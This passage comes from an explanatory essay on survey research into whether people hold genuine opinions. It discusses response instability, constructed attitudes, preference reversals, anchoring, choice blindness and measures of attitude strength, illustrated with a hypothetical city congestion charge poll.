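Jenke and King reject the explanation that many people have no preferences, but they rely largely on earlier research. They cite Achen, Erikson and the study that averaged many questions. They also note that thousands of surveys have found systematic patterns and that attempts to change people's minds have a poor record. However, Achen's and Erikson's methods find stable positions even when many people answer at random, and surveys would find systematic patterns even if only half the public had opinions.

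The average instability of 23 percent is also consistent with two different explanations. Everyone could lean to one side and answer accordingly 87 percent of the time, since 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 is about 0.23. Or, as in Converse's black-and-white model, 54 percent of people could have fixed opinions while the other 46 percent choose between the two sides with equal probability.

As in the earlier comparison with Converse's model, three survey waves can't distinguish the two if each population splits evenly between the sides, but a fourth wave can. The following figures are calculated, not taken from surveys.

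| Answers over four waves | Everyone leans, p = 0.87 | 54% fixed, 46% toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 56.6% | 59.8% |
| Three on one side, one on the other | 35.4% | 23.0% |
| Two on each side | 7.9% | 17.3% |

The two explanations predict similar shares of people who give the same answer all four times. They differ more on even splits, because people who lean one way would rarely give each answer twice, while people who answer at random often would. A survey of 1,000 respondents could easily distinguish an even-split share of 8 percent from one of 17 percent.

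The calculation assumes that nobody changes their mind, remembers an earlier answer or leaves the panel, and that each person's answers are independent given their leaning. It also assumes that everyone in the leaning population leans equally strongly. Jenke and King's data on candidate choices can't be used for this test, because the researchers usually asked for the same choice only twice. When they asked a third time, they first told people what they had chosen or that their answers had differed.

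Real populations probably fall somewhere between these two, as Hill and Kriesi's Swiss panel suggests. More waves would give a better estimate of how strongly each person leans, but they couldn't show whether someone who doesn't lean at all is torn or has no opinion.

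## Whether asking creates the opinion

Researchers who call an opinion "constructed" may mean any of three things. Some mean that people assemble their answers on the spot from lasting materials, such as memories, values and party loyalties. Others mean that the survey procedure, including the wording, order and form of the questions, determines the answer. Still others mean that answering leaves people with an opinion they didn't have before. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, someone might work out their view of a policy afresh each time they are asked and still reach the same view however the question is put. Or the wording might determine their answer one day but have no effect on their opinion by the next.

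| What "constructed" may mean | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People assemble answers from lasting materials | Answers shift predictably with what people have in mind, and stay the same when the same things come to mind |
| The procedure determines the answer | The same people rank the same options differently under two procedures, more often than random error can explain |
| Answering leaves an opinion behind | People who have answered later think or act differently from similar people whom nobody asked |

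### Answers assembled from lasting materials

Schwarz, like Zaller and Feldman, argues that people assemble their opinions when asked, using the considerations that come to mind. He attributes stable answers to information that comes to mind every time. In *The Construction of Attitudes*, Schwarz and Bohner (2001) attribute changes in answers to information that comes to mind only because of something recent, such as the previous question.

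Suppose Anna rates the charge from −5 to +5 by averaging whatever thoughts come to mind. If she has two thoughts that cancel out, and an earlier question about road deaths adds a third worth +5, her rating rises from 0 to about 1.7. If she had nine thoughts that averaged zero, the same question would raise it only to 0.5. Schwarz likewise expects new information to matter most to people who have little else in mind, whose other thoughts conflict, or who find the new information more extreme than the rest.

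The account also predicts when a favourable reminder will lower a rating. Schwarz and Diederik Stapel asked some people which party Colin Powell, a widely respected American general, had recently joined. The answer was the Republican Party, and these people then rated it more favourably than people who weren't asked about him. They asked others which party had invited Powell to run for president, an offer he had declined, and this group rated the Republicans less favourably. Schwarz and Bohner explain that the first question led people to count Powell as part of the party, while the second made him a standard that the rest of the party failed to meet.

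Some context effects don't come from people assembling opinions when asked. Schwarz and Hippler asked people to rate politicians on a scale whose lowest point read "don't think highly of him". People took this to mean having no good thoughts about the politician when the numbers ran from 0 to 10, but having bad thoughts about him when they ran from −5 to +5. Every politician was rated more favorably on the second scale. Schwarz and Bohner accept that people with fixed opinions would also give higher ratings on that scale, because changing the numbers in effect changed the question.

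Schwarz uses the same principle to explain when opinions predict behaviour. A judgment should predict a later action if the person thinks of similar things both times. In one experiment he cites, people's opinions of former drug users better predicted how they treated a particular former user when the man fitted the picture they had described two weeks earlier. Someone rating a car in a consumer survey may consider only a few of its features, but she will consider many more before buying a car.

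These findings are good evidence that people assemble many of their answers, but they are compatible with a lasting attitude. If the same memories and values come to Anna's mind and lead her to support the charge every time, something about her has lasted. Tourangeau calls the lasting stock of beliefs the attitude. Schwarz calls what people make from those beliefs a "judgment" and sees no need to posit anything more. The disagreement matters little to the council, because both expect Anna to support the charge again.

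### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Preference reversal makes it harder to find an underlying preference by averaging over many procedures, which might work if the procedure merely brought different thoughts to mind. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. Someone who ranks one bet above the other should both choose it and price it higher.

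One college student saw the following pair of bets. The points were worth money, and his price for each bet was the lowest amount for which he would sell the right to play it.

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36, to win 1,600 points | 35 in 36, to win 400 points |
| Chance of losing | 25 in 36, to lose 150 points | 1 in 36, to lose 100 points |
| Average gain | 385 points | 386 points |
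| Times he chose it | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| His three selling prices | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

One man always chose Bet B but always put a higher price on Bet A. Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed him for half an hour about the contradiction. At the start, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices. Yet an experimenter could use them to take points from him. She could sell him Bet A for 550 points, his latest price, let him swap it for Bet B, which he preferred, and buy Bet B back for 400. He would again own neither bet but would have lost 150 points, and she could repeat the same trades.

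In the largest of the 1971 experiments, 173 students made hypothetical choices between two bets and set hypothetical prices for them. They chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83 percent of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one in only 6 percent of cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic fitted a model in which each person has one true ranking and makes random errors in both tasks, but it couldn't reproduce their results.

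Assuming that only the choices were random comes closer to the actual results. If students had chosen by tossing a coin but priced the bets sincerely, about 88 percent would have put a higher price on the riskier bet, whichever bet they had chosen. The actual figures were 83 percent after choosing the safer bet and 94 percent after choosing the riskier one. But most students said their preferences were moderate or strong, and 65 percent never described one as slight. They were just as sure of the choices they later contradicted. The student in the table also chose the same bet three times, which would happen only one time in four with coin tosses.

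Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people handle each task. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the chance of losing, usually by too little. Choosing offers no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. A much larger prize on the riskier bet led more people to price it higher but did not affect their choices, while a larger possible loss on it led more people to choose the safer bet but did not affect the prices.

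Real money didn't remove the effect. Of 14 students who played for their winnings after careful instruction, six reversed every time they chose the safer bet and five did so sometimes. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that poor incentives or confusion had caused the results, but the reversals persisted in their experiments. Slovic concluded more generally in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form preferences as they state them, and that different ways of asking produce different preferences.

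The experiments don't show that any procedure can produce any answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed each pair so that the two bets had nearly the same average gain but differed in ways that tend to make people choose one and put a higher price on the other. If both bets paid 400 points and one had a much better chance of winning, almost everyone would choose that bet and put a higher price on it.

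### Prices from arbitrary numbers

Even a number unrelated to a product can change the price people say they would pay for it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases, so the students had a reason to be honest.

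Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the ordinary one. They knew that the keyboard was worth more to them than the trackball, but not how much it was worth. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

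In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise before setting prices for listening to it again, so they knew what they were pricing. One group was first asked to consider hearing it again for 10 cents, and another for 50 cents. The first group then demanded an average of 40 cents, and the second 60 cents. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, and the gap between them didn't shrink over nine rounds.

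A later version used the students' identification numbers again and made the noise ten times longer. Students with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average and those with low numbers $3.55. The number made no difference to how they afterwards ranked the noise against events such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The arbitrary number had changed the price they put on the noise but apparently not how unpleasant they found it.

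Replications have produced mixed results. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis) found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List later reported failing to replicate the noise experiment, though *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013) argues that the replication's results were consistent with the original. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports new experiments with 392 people, which found clear effects, roughly in the middle of the range that earlier researchers had reported. Neither how people got their number nor whether they took part in a class or a laboratory explained why earlier results had differed so much.

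*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect appears smaller or absent when the number is random or when people have a financial incentive to answer well. The keyboard experiment had both features, so its threefold price difference is probably not typical. A question such as "Would you pay five euros to drive into the centre?" is more worrying for a council, because people may reasonably take the five euros as a hint about what the charge should be.

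### Defending an answer they never gave

Ariely and colleagues also suggest that an arbitrary first answer becomes a precedent. In one experiment, 44 students said how much they would need to be paid to listen to three different noises. Half of them were asked to consider 10 cents before the first noise, 50 before the second and 90 before the third, while the other half considered the same amounts in reverse order. For the third noise, the students who had started at 10 cents still demanded less than the others, 45 cents compared with 63, even though they had just considered 90. Their first price had carried over to a different noise, at least for the 25 minutes of the experiment.

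Choice-blindness experiments test whether people come to hold an opinion after being shown an answer they never gave. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked passers-by in Sweden to rate, on paper, their agreement with statements about moral principles or current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email. When participants turned the page, hidden patches came off two of the statements and exposed versions with the opposite meaning next to the original ratings. The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Sixty-nine percent failed to notice at least one of the two changes, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes before.

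In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and colleagues used the method during a Swedish election campaign. They asked people how they intended to vote, then gave them a questionnaire on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly changed the answers so that each person appeared to favour the other side. People detected no more than 22 percent of the changes, and 92 percent accepted a summary score that put them in the opposing camp. When asked again about their vote, 48 percent seemed open to switching coalitions, compared with at most 10 percent in ordinary polls. But the 48 percent included people who were already undecided, and only about one in ten moved from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other.

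People might accept a false answer for reasons that have little to do with their opinions. They may skim the altered statement, assume they misread it the first time, or not want to contradict a researcher holding their questionnaire. If these were the only reasons, the effect should disappear when they later answer in private.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues altered some of the answers that 140 people had given on political issues. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give reasons for them. People corrected about half of the changes. Everyone rated the same issues again later in the session and a week later. Both groups had moved towards the false answers, and those who had given reasons had moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people produced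 the same results.

This is the best evidence that giving an answer can create an opinion, because the researchers chose the answer, so people's prior leanings can't explain which way they moved. The effect was larger among people who gave reasons, which suggests that arguing for a position helped to create it. Schwarz and Bohner cite an older experiment that fits this explanation, in which Salancik and Conway asked people which religious activities they took part in. People ticked more activities when the list used the word "sometimes" than when it used "frequently", and those who had ticked more then described themselves as more religious, apparently because they inferred their views from their own answers.

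A week is a short time for an opinion to last, however, and ordinary surveys don't falsify people's answers or ask them to defend each one. The participants also had no chance to discuss the issue with friends who knew their usual views and might quickly have corrected them.

### Being interviewed again and again

Panels offer a more natural test, because their members answer the same questions for years without trickery. Researchers call the effect of earlier interviews on later answers panel conditioning. Patrick Sturgis, Nick Allum and Ian Brunton-Smith studied it in *Attitudes Over Time* (2009), using a large British household panel. They proposed that an interview prompts people to think about its subjects and discuss them afterwards, so their opinions are firmer by the next wave. As they expected, answers to attitude questions became more reliable and stable over successive waves, and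 fewer people gave noncommittal answers.

Other processes could produce the same trend. People with few opinions may be more likely to leave the panel, and those who stay may get better at using the answer scales. A stronger design would randomly assign people to join the panel at different times, then compare newcomers and long-standing members in the same month.

If answering makes people's answers firmer, it also biases the results of the three-wave formulas, which assume that reliability stays the same. Suppose that nobody changes their mind, but practice raises reliability from 0.3 in the first wave to 0.4 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The correlations would be 0.35 between the first two waves, 0.45 between the last two and 0.39 between the first and third. The formulas would then give a stability of 0.87 over the first interval, wrongly suggesting that some people had changed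 their minds, and 1.12 over the second, which is impossible.

Answering a survey question does not always create a lasting opinion. On Converse's question about power and housing, people who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 gave answers in 1960 that were unrelated to their 1958 answers. If answering in 1958 had given them an opinion, they should have tended to repeat that answer in 1960. Thinking harder about a question may not create a lasting opinion either, judging by the stop-and-think results in Zaller and Feldman's pilot study.

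A question can also change what people do. Schwarz cites research by Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein in which asking people whether they intended to buy an expensive item affected whether they bought one. This is evidence that questions have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that the question created the wish to buy, because it may have reminded people of a wish they already had.

### Whether there is a preference to find

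In these experiments, people's answers depend on the procedure, and there is no reason to trust one procedure over the others to reveal what people really prefer. A sceptic may draw the sweeping conclusion that they have no preference to find.

Many answers depend on the procedure, but not all do. Arbitrary numbers changed how much people would pay for a keyboard, but people still ranked it above a trackball. In the 2018 experiments, people corrected about half of the altered answers, although accepting them would have been easier. Some opinions would probably stay the same under any reasonable procedure. A delivery driver who enters the city centre ten times a day might vote against the charge, pay to avoid it, rank it below a fare rise, and object at once if someone altered his questionnaire. The sceptical argument doesn't apply to him, because his answers don't depend on the procedure.

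For the remaining cases, Schwarz quotes Eagly and Chaiken, who argue much as Pierce and Rose do that answers vary around a lasting attitude. This explanation works well when the variation is random, but the student with the two bets preferred Bet B whenever he chose and Bet A whenever he set a price. If a researcher used each task equally often, he would appear indifferent, and if she used three pricing tasks for every choice, he would appear to prefer Bet A. His average depends on the mix of tasks, so someone still has to decide which tasks should count.

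In a 1996 essay, Plott, who had himself confirmed the evidence for preference reversals, proposed that people discover their preferences through practice. Their first choices in an unfamiliar situation may be impulsive and inconsistent, but with repetition, real stakes and feedback they come to choose as though they had a stable ranking. On this view, the answers people give after practice best reflect their preferences, and contradictions like the student's come from inexperience.

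Lichtenstein and Slovic found some evidence for his view. They interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money and pressed them about their contradictions. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more changed after seeing how an experimenter could keep taking their points. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. But the nine who changed may have invented a consistent ranking to satisfy the interviewer rather than discovered one they already held, and the interviews can't distinguish between the two.

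The noise experiments count against Plott. Nine rounds with real payments didn't bring the two groups' prices together. Ariely and colleagues then had 53 students bid against each other in small auctions. Within each auction, bids converged over time, but on a price that depended on the arbitrary number the group had started with. People who had first considered one dollar earned an average of 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. Plott could answer that nine rounds are too few, or that people in the auctions got no feedback that they had asked too much. Both replies are fair, but his hypothesis becomes hard to test if every failure is taken to mean only that people needed more practice.

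Practice of this kind is also rare in politics. Someone who buys lunch every day soon learns which sandwiches she likes. A voter may have to decide about a city-centre charge only once, and her vote has almost no effect on whether it is introduced, so she gets little feedback on whether she decided well. Discovery through practice therefore explains shopping preferences better than policy opinions, except where people live with a policy long enough to judge it from experience.

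Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what a person would choose without them. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this approach for assuming that each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose consistent preferences are distorted by the person's psychology. They find no psychological theory that explains where this agent's preferences would come from. For example, a man might choose cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Unlimited attention, memory and self-control would not necessarily make his choice consistent, because seeing the cake first may make him want it more without any error in his reasoning.

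Their criticism is persuasive against the assumption that a complete and consistent ranking underlies everyone's answers. It also gives good reason to doubt that removing errors will always identify one right procedure. But people may still have some preferences. The man in the cafeteria may be torn between cake and fruit and still prefer either to the soup, wherever the soup is placed.

A procedure can also suit one purpose without suiting every other. If the council plans a referendum, it wants to know how people will vote after a campaign. Schwarz's matching principle suggests asking them to choose between the ballot options after hearing arguments from both sides. If the council wants to set the price of the charge, a plain choice won't provide enough information, so it has to ask about money and risk suggesting a number. An AI aggregator that combined the two kinds of answer without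 recording how people gave them would mix up answers to different questions.

Ariely and colleagues themselves suggest that a buyer has a range of acceptable prices before she is asked, say from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. She would refuse to pay $40 and gladly pay $3, and the procedure determines only what she does within that range. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues report that arbitrary numbers had more influence when they fell within the range of prices people might plausibly pay. Anna may likewise firmly favour a one-euro charge and firmly oppose a ten-euro one, but have no settled view on four euros. The council could find the limits of her range by asking about several prices in several ways and seeing which of her answers stay the same.

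## Attitude strength as a sign of a genuine opinion

Few polls have room to ask about several prices in several ways. A quicker method is to ask people for their opinion and then how important it is to them, or how sure they are of it. If these answers predicted which opinions last, the council could tell Anna's firm views from her passing ones in a single interview.

Psychologists use such questions to predict attitude strength, which is how far an attitude lasts, resists change, and guides thought and action. Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty proposed this definition in 1995. It has four parts, which a firm supporter of the charge would show as follows:

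- Her opinion lasts, so she gives the same answer in June as in March.
- It resists change, so she still supports the charge after reading a good leaflet against it.
- It shapes her thinking, so she looks harder for flaws in a study that says the charge would hurt shops.
- It guides her behaviour, so she votes for the charge in a referendum.

An opinion can have one of these features without another. One that nobody has challenged may last for years and then change at the first good argument. But the features are also connected, because an opinion can hardly guide someone's vote in June if she dropped it in April. *Attitude stability as a moderator* (Conner, 2021) found that more stable attitudes predicted behaviour better. The effect was weaker but still present in studies with three or four waves instead of two.

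### Avoiding a circular explanation

Suppose a researcher says that Anna gave the same answer twice because her attitude is strong. If his only evidence that it is strong is that she gave the same answer twice, his explanation is circular. Smith similarly complained that Pierce and Rose had defined attitudes so that no amount of switching between answers could count as evidence that a person lacked one.

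Psychologists avoid circular reasoning by separating the four defining features from the attributes they use to predict them. These attributes include importance, certainty, knowledge, extremity, ambivalence, and accessibility, which is how readily an attitude comes to mind. For example, a researcher can measure importance in March and see whether the people who called the charge important are more likely to repeat their answers in June. Predictions like this can be tested, and they have turned out to be wrong for some attributes.

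The reasoning becomes circular again if researchers count something as an attribute of strength only when it predicts stability. Even a successful prediction doesn't show why an opinion is stable. Being certain may make Anna's opinion last, or she may feel certain because she has noticed that she always says the same thing.

### Questions and tasks

Researchers can measure most attributes by asking people about their attitude or by giving them a task. The questions below are adapted to the city-centre charge.

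| Attribute | Question | Task or calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How important is the charge to you? How deeply do you care about it? | Sorting statements about the charge |
| Certainty | How certain are you about what you think of the charge? | Timing how fast people pair the charge with words like "sure" or "doubtful" |
| Knowledge | How much do you know about the charge? | A quiz, or a list of everything the person knows |
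| Elaboration (amount of thought) | How much thought have you given to the charge? | A list of the person's thoughts |
| Accessibility | How quickly does your opinion come to mind? | Response time |
| Ambivalence | How conflicted are your thoughts and feelings about the charge? | Separate ratings of its good and bad sides |
| Moral conviction | How far does your opinion reflect your core moral beliefs? | |
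| Extremity | | Distance of the answer from the middle of the scale |

A computer measures response time from the end of the question to the person's answer. Some people answer every question slowly, so researchers need to compare this time with the same person's speed on other questions. A quick answer may mean that the person already had an opinion, or that they didn't bother to think, like the respondents in Jenke and King's surveys who chose between candidates in two seconds and switched half the time.

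A common formula for ambivalence averages the positive and negative ratings and subtracts the difference between them. If Anna rates the good side of the charge 4 and the bad side 4, her score is 4 − 0 = 4. If she rates them 4 and 1, her score is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The score can be high even if she has never noticed the conflict.

Asking people how important an issue is also has problems. Sherif, Kelly and colleagues, in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, point out that people rank pressing social issues highly until the list includes matters closer to their own lives. They preferred a task that never mentions importance. In one of their studies, Indian students at American universities sorted 50 statements about India into as many piles as they liked, from unfavourable to favourable, then said which piles they found acceptable or objectionable. Ten committed nationalists used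 an average of 3.0 piles, objected to 30 statements and left 4 unjudged, while ten students who were not active in Indian affairs used 4.6 piles, objected to 15 statements and left 13 unjudged.

The same task can distinguish a moderate opinion from a weak one. Sherif and colleagues describe research on a 1966 Senate campaign in Texas, when many Democrats were undecided or only mildly favoured a candidate. The politically active among them rejected about as many statements as people with extreme positions did, while the inactive left many statements unjudged. A measure based only on extremity would have classed both groups' opinions as weak.

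The psychologist John Bassili argued in 1996 that tasks measure attitude strength better than questions do, because people seldom store impressions of their own attitudes. On this view, Anna might have to construct her answer to "How certain are you?" just as she constructs her opinion of the charge. A more recent review, *Attitude Strength* (2023), treats both kinds of measure as useful. But they can give quite different results, so pollsters who report "ambivalence" or "knowledge" need to say which kind they used.

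### One strength or several

If all these attributes reflected a single underlying strength, pollsters could measure it by asking about any one of them or by combining several into a score. Krosnick and colleagues tested this in 1993 using confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether an assumed set of underlying factors can reproduce the correlations among people's answers. They found that the attributes were related, but each was best treated as a separate factor.

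Data from Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022), in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, show why a single factor fits badly. They asked 477 British adults about six ways of protecting people from Covid-19, such as wearing a face covering. If one factor lay behind four attributes, the correlation between any two would be the product of their links to that factor. Dividing the four into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations should then give the same result however one forms the pairs. For certainty, knowledge, importance and moral conviction, the results are:

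- certainty with knowledge, and importance with moral conviction: 0.53 × 0.77 = 0.41
- certainty with importance, and knowledge with moral conviction: 0.61 × 0.38 = 0.23
- certainty with moral conviction, and knowledge with importance: 0.48 × 0.44 = 0.21

The first product is nearly twice the others, so certainty correlates with knowledge, and importance with moral conviction, more strongly than a single factor can explain. Feeling conflicted and having thoughts and feelings that pointed in opposite directions are both measures of ambivalence, but their correlation was only 0.19.

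Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) conclude that attitude strength is an umbrella term for several outcomes with different causes, not a single psychological property. A retired engineer might know a great deal about a proposed congestion charge and be certain that it would reduce traffic, but not care whether the council introduces it. Averaging his answers would give him a similar score to someone who is moderately informed and moderately concerned, and would hide the difference between them.

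### How well importance and certainty predict stability

Conner and colleagues measured people's attitudes twice, a month apart, and compared the answers. Stability correlated with importance at 0.42, certainty at 0.38, moral conviction at 0.36 and people's own rating of their knowledge at 0.29. It correlated with feeling conflicted at −0.34. The amount of thought people said they had given the matter was almost unrelated to stability, with a correlation of 0.07.

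A correlation of 0.42 is useful but leaves a lot of room for error. If researchers split people into halves by how important they considered an issue and by how stable their opinions on it were, and the two splits correlated at 0.42, then 71 percent of those who considered the issue more important would be in the more stable half, compared with 29 percent of those who considered it less important.

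Part of this link may come from the scale. Most people strongly favoured the Covid measures, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7. Favourability correlated with stability at 0.49, more than any strength attribute did, and with importance at 0.78. Someone who ticks 7 for almost everything can easily repeat that answer a month later. When Conner and colleagues compared all eight attributes together, importance was the best predictor of stability, but they didn't adjust for favourability in that comparison.

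Luttrell and Togans (2020) got different results for importance. In five studies covering 19 topics, including coffee, gun control and Donald Trump, they tested how well people's first answers predicted the answers they gave between two days and two months later. After controlling for the other attributes, they found that people who were more certain gave more stable answers in four of the five studies. In the study that included coffee and football, for example, the slope linking first to second answers was 0.67 for a person of average certainty and rose by 0.04 for each extra point on an 11-point certainty scale. Importance had no clear effect in two studies and went with less stable answers in two others, though in one of these the effect disappeared when they tested importance alone. The remaining study didn't measure importance.

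Their main interest was moral conviction, which predicted stability more consistently. Across all the studies, the slope was 0.85 for people who saw their attitude as more moral than average and 0.73 for those who saw it as less so. A slope of 0.73 means two people who were 10 points apart on a 100-point scale in the first survey would be about 7 points apart in the second, so even the weaker attitudes were fairly stable.

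Certainty can also mean different things depending on what a person is certain about. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020) analysed a panel of Florida voters who described themselves as "pro-choice", "pro-life" or neither in early 1999 and again about four months later. Of 418 people, 75 percent gave the same answer both times, and 10 percent switched sides. Interviewers had measured certainty by asking how strongly people agreed that their views on abortion were "absolutely correct".

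Among people with few mixed feelings, each extra point on the five-point certainty scale reduced the odds of a changed answer by about 31 percent. Among those with more mixed feelings, certainty made no clear difference. When Luttrell and colleagues estimated a single effect of certainty for everyone, controlling for mixed feelings, they found no clear effect. They suggest that certainty makes people trust whatever reaction comes to mind. If that reaction is always the same, certainty makes the answer more stable, but if it varies, certainty may make the answer less stable, as three earlier studies of students had found. This pattern fits Zaller and Feldman's account of answers drawn from mixed considerations, and it is another reason not to add the attributes into one score.

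Some people may be more consistent than others, whatever the subject. *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* introduces the Personal Attitude Stability Scale, 11 items that measure how stable people believe their attitudes are. Scores were reliable over five weeks. On several distinct topics, first answers predicted later answers better for people with high scores. Stability is therefore partly a trait of the person, and someone with a low score may still have sincere opinions but revise them often.

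Luttrell and Togans checked whether a similar trait, a person's general tendency to moralise, explained their own results. The trait had no clear effect on stability, but seeing a particular attitude as moral did. At least for moral conviction, the link with stability seems to depend on the particular opinion and not only on the person.

### Copied, mistaken, weak and manufactured opinions

An opinion can be strong without being genuine in every sense that matters to a council. Suppose a man has supported the charge since a mayor from his party proposed it. He hands out leaflets, calls the issue very important and gives the same answer in every wave, but he would have opposed it if the mayor had. His opinion has all the features of strength as long as his party keeps its position.

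Such an opinion is no less likely to be borrowed when it is important to the person, because people also learn from their group what to care about. Sherif and colleagues had an observer follow seven groups of friends at an American high school for 14 months and note how much each group cared about personal appearance and about life after graduation. They found that people were more involved in a subject when it had a higher priority in their group. A question about importance would therefore correctly show that the man cares about the charge, but not whether he has reasons of his own. To find that out, the council would have to ask what he would think if the mayor dropped the plan, or wait until the mayor dropped it and see whether his opinion changed.

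Suppose a cleaner is certain that the charge will apply to her bus fare, when it applies only to cars. She strongly opposes it and says that she knows a lot about it. Her opinion is real, and the poll is right to record it, but the council learns little from it about whether she objects to the policy itself. Strength questions may even make her look like a model respondent, because self-rated knowledge counts as a sign of strength whether or not the person's beliefs are true. A factual question would reveal the mistake. If she still opposed the charge after learning the facts, that would show that her opposition had another basis, or at least that it could outlast its original one.

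Conversely, a weak opinion can be genuine. A retired man slightly prefers the charge because he likes quiet streets, but he is unsure and doesn't much care. If he leans the same way each time he is asked, he has an opinion, and discarding it could distort the result. Suppose that 300 people in a city have strong opinions, of whom 40 percent support the charge, and 700 have weak leanings, of whom 60 percent support it. Then 120 + 420 = 540 of the 1,000 people are in favour, but a poll that counted only strong opinions would report 40 percent support and get the majority wrong. The council might have good reasons to give more weight to people who care more, but that would be a decision about fairness and wouldn't show who has an opinion.

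The interview can also produce the certainty it measures. In an experiment by the psychologists Jamie Barden and Richard Petty, students read arguments for a new university internet policy and then took either an easy or a very hard quiz on them. The researchers told the students that their results reflected how much they had thought about the arguments. Those who took the easy quiz were no more favourable to the policy than those who took the hard one, but they believed they had thought about it more, were more certain of their attitudes and were more willing to act on them.

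A survey could have a similar effect by accident if it asked easy factual questions before asking how certain people were. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) and the earlier work on panel conditioning suggest that repeated interviews may also change attitudes. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people become attached to positions they have just defended. Opinions that begin this way may last and guide behaviour, so they could come to meet every part of the definition of a strong attitude. But the council would learn little from them about what people thought before it asked.

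Some people also tend to be certain whatever the subject. The psychologist Kenneth DeMarree, quoted in TherapyToronto's *Study looks at what predicts certainty*, says that certainty in an attitude is generally related to certainty in a person's other attitudes, even when the attitude "has not been formed yet". Someone who had never heard of the charge might therefore say she is sure of her answer because she is usually sure. Researchers could allow for this by asking people how certain they are about several unrelated subjects and checking whether they are more certain about the charge.

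### Adding a strength question to a poll

Suppose the council's poll asks people whether the charge is very important to them, with these invented results for 1,000 people:

| | Very important | Less important | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Oppose | 200 | 200 | 400 |

A clear majority supports the charge, but most of the people who care a lot about it are opposed. Both facts matter if the council plans a referendum. In the Covid study, more favourable attitudes to a protective measure predicted full compliance a month later among people who attached a lot of importance to it, but not among those who attached relatively little. This difference remained when Conner and colleagues controlled for how stable people's attitudes were. The 480 less committed supporters may therefore be less likely to vote as they answered, or to vote at all, although voting on a local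 charge is very different from wearing a mask.

The question about importance can also help the council check the wording of its survey. Roberts (2017), in *Cognitive style, attitude importance and response quality*, proposed adding such questions to a Swiss survey, partly because weaker attitudes are more easily affected by how a survey asks about them. The council could give two versions of its question about the charge to random halves of the sample. If the results differed only among people who attached little importance to the charge, the council could trust the other respondents' answers more.

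People can rate an issue as important even if their opinion on it is uninformed, borrowed from others or formed during the interview, and they can hold a real opinion on an issue they rate as unimportant. The council would learn more about the 480 less committed supporters by asking them the same question again a few months later. It should use the importance ratings from the first interview, because people who remember giving the same answer before may call the issue important for that reason.

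## Issue publics and who holds stable opinions

Some of the people who tell the council that the charge is very important to them may have no firm view on school places or foreign aid. This fits Converse's view that the public divides into issue publics, each a minority of citizens who care about an issue and hold firm opinions on it, so that different people lack opinions on different issues. For example, a man who takes an interest in policies affecting Black Americans may be indifferent to foreign aid. Converse thought that only an issue's own public writes to newspapers or changes its votes over it.

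### One informed group or many small ones

In 1950, the political scientist Gabriel Almond thought that a small "attentive public" follows the news closely and forms opinions on a wide range of foreign policy issues, while most people form few. Anand and Krosnick (2003), in *The Impact of Attitudes toward Foreign Policy Goals on Public Preferences*, contrast this with the view that Jon Krosnick had developed from Converse's idea. Krosnick doubts that anyone could learn about dozens of issues, form opinions on all of them and act on each. Caring about an issue also takes constant attention. In this view, people therefore commit themselves to a handful of issues at most, which they choose based on their material interests, the groups they identify with and their values.

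| | One attentive public | Many issue publics |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives stable answers | The same well-informed people on every issue | Different people on different issues |
| Best predictor of a stable answer | General political knowledge | How much the person cares about that issue |
| Someone with a firm view on the charge | Probably has firm views on most other issues | Probably has few other firm views |
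| A typical citizen | Has few firm views or none | Has firm views on one or two issues |

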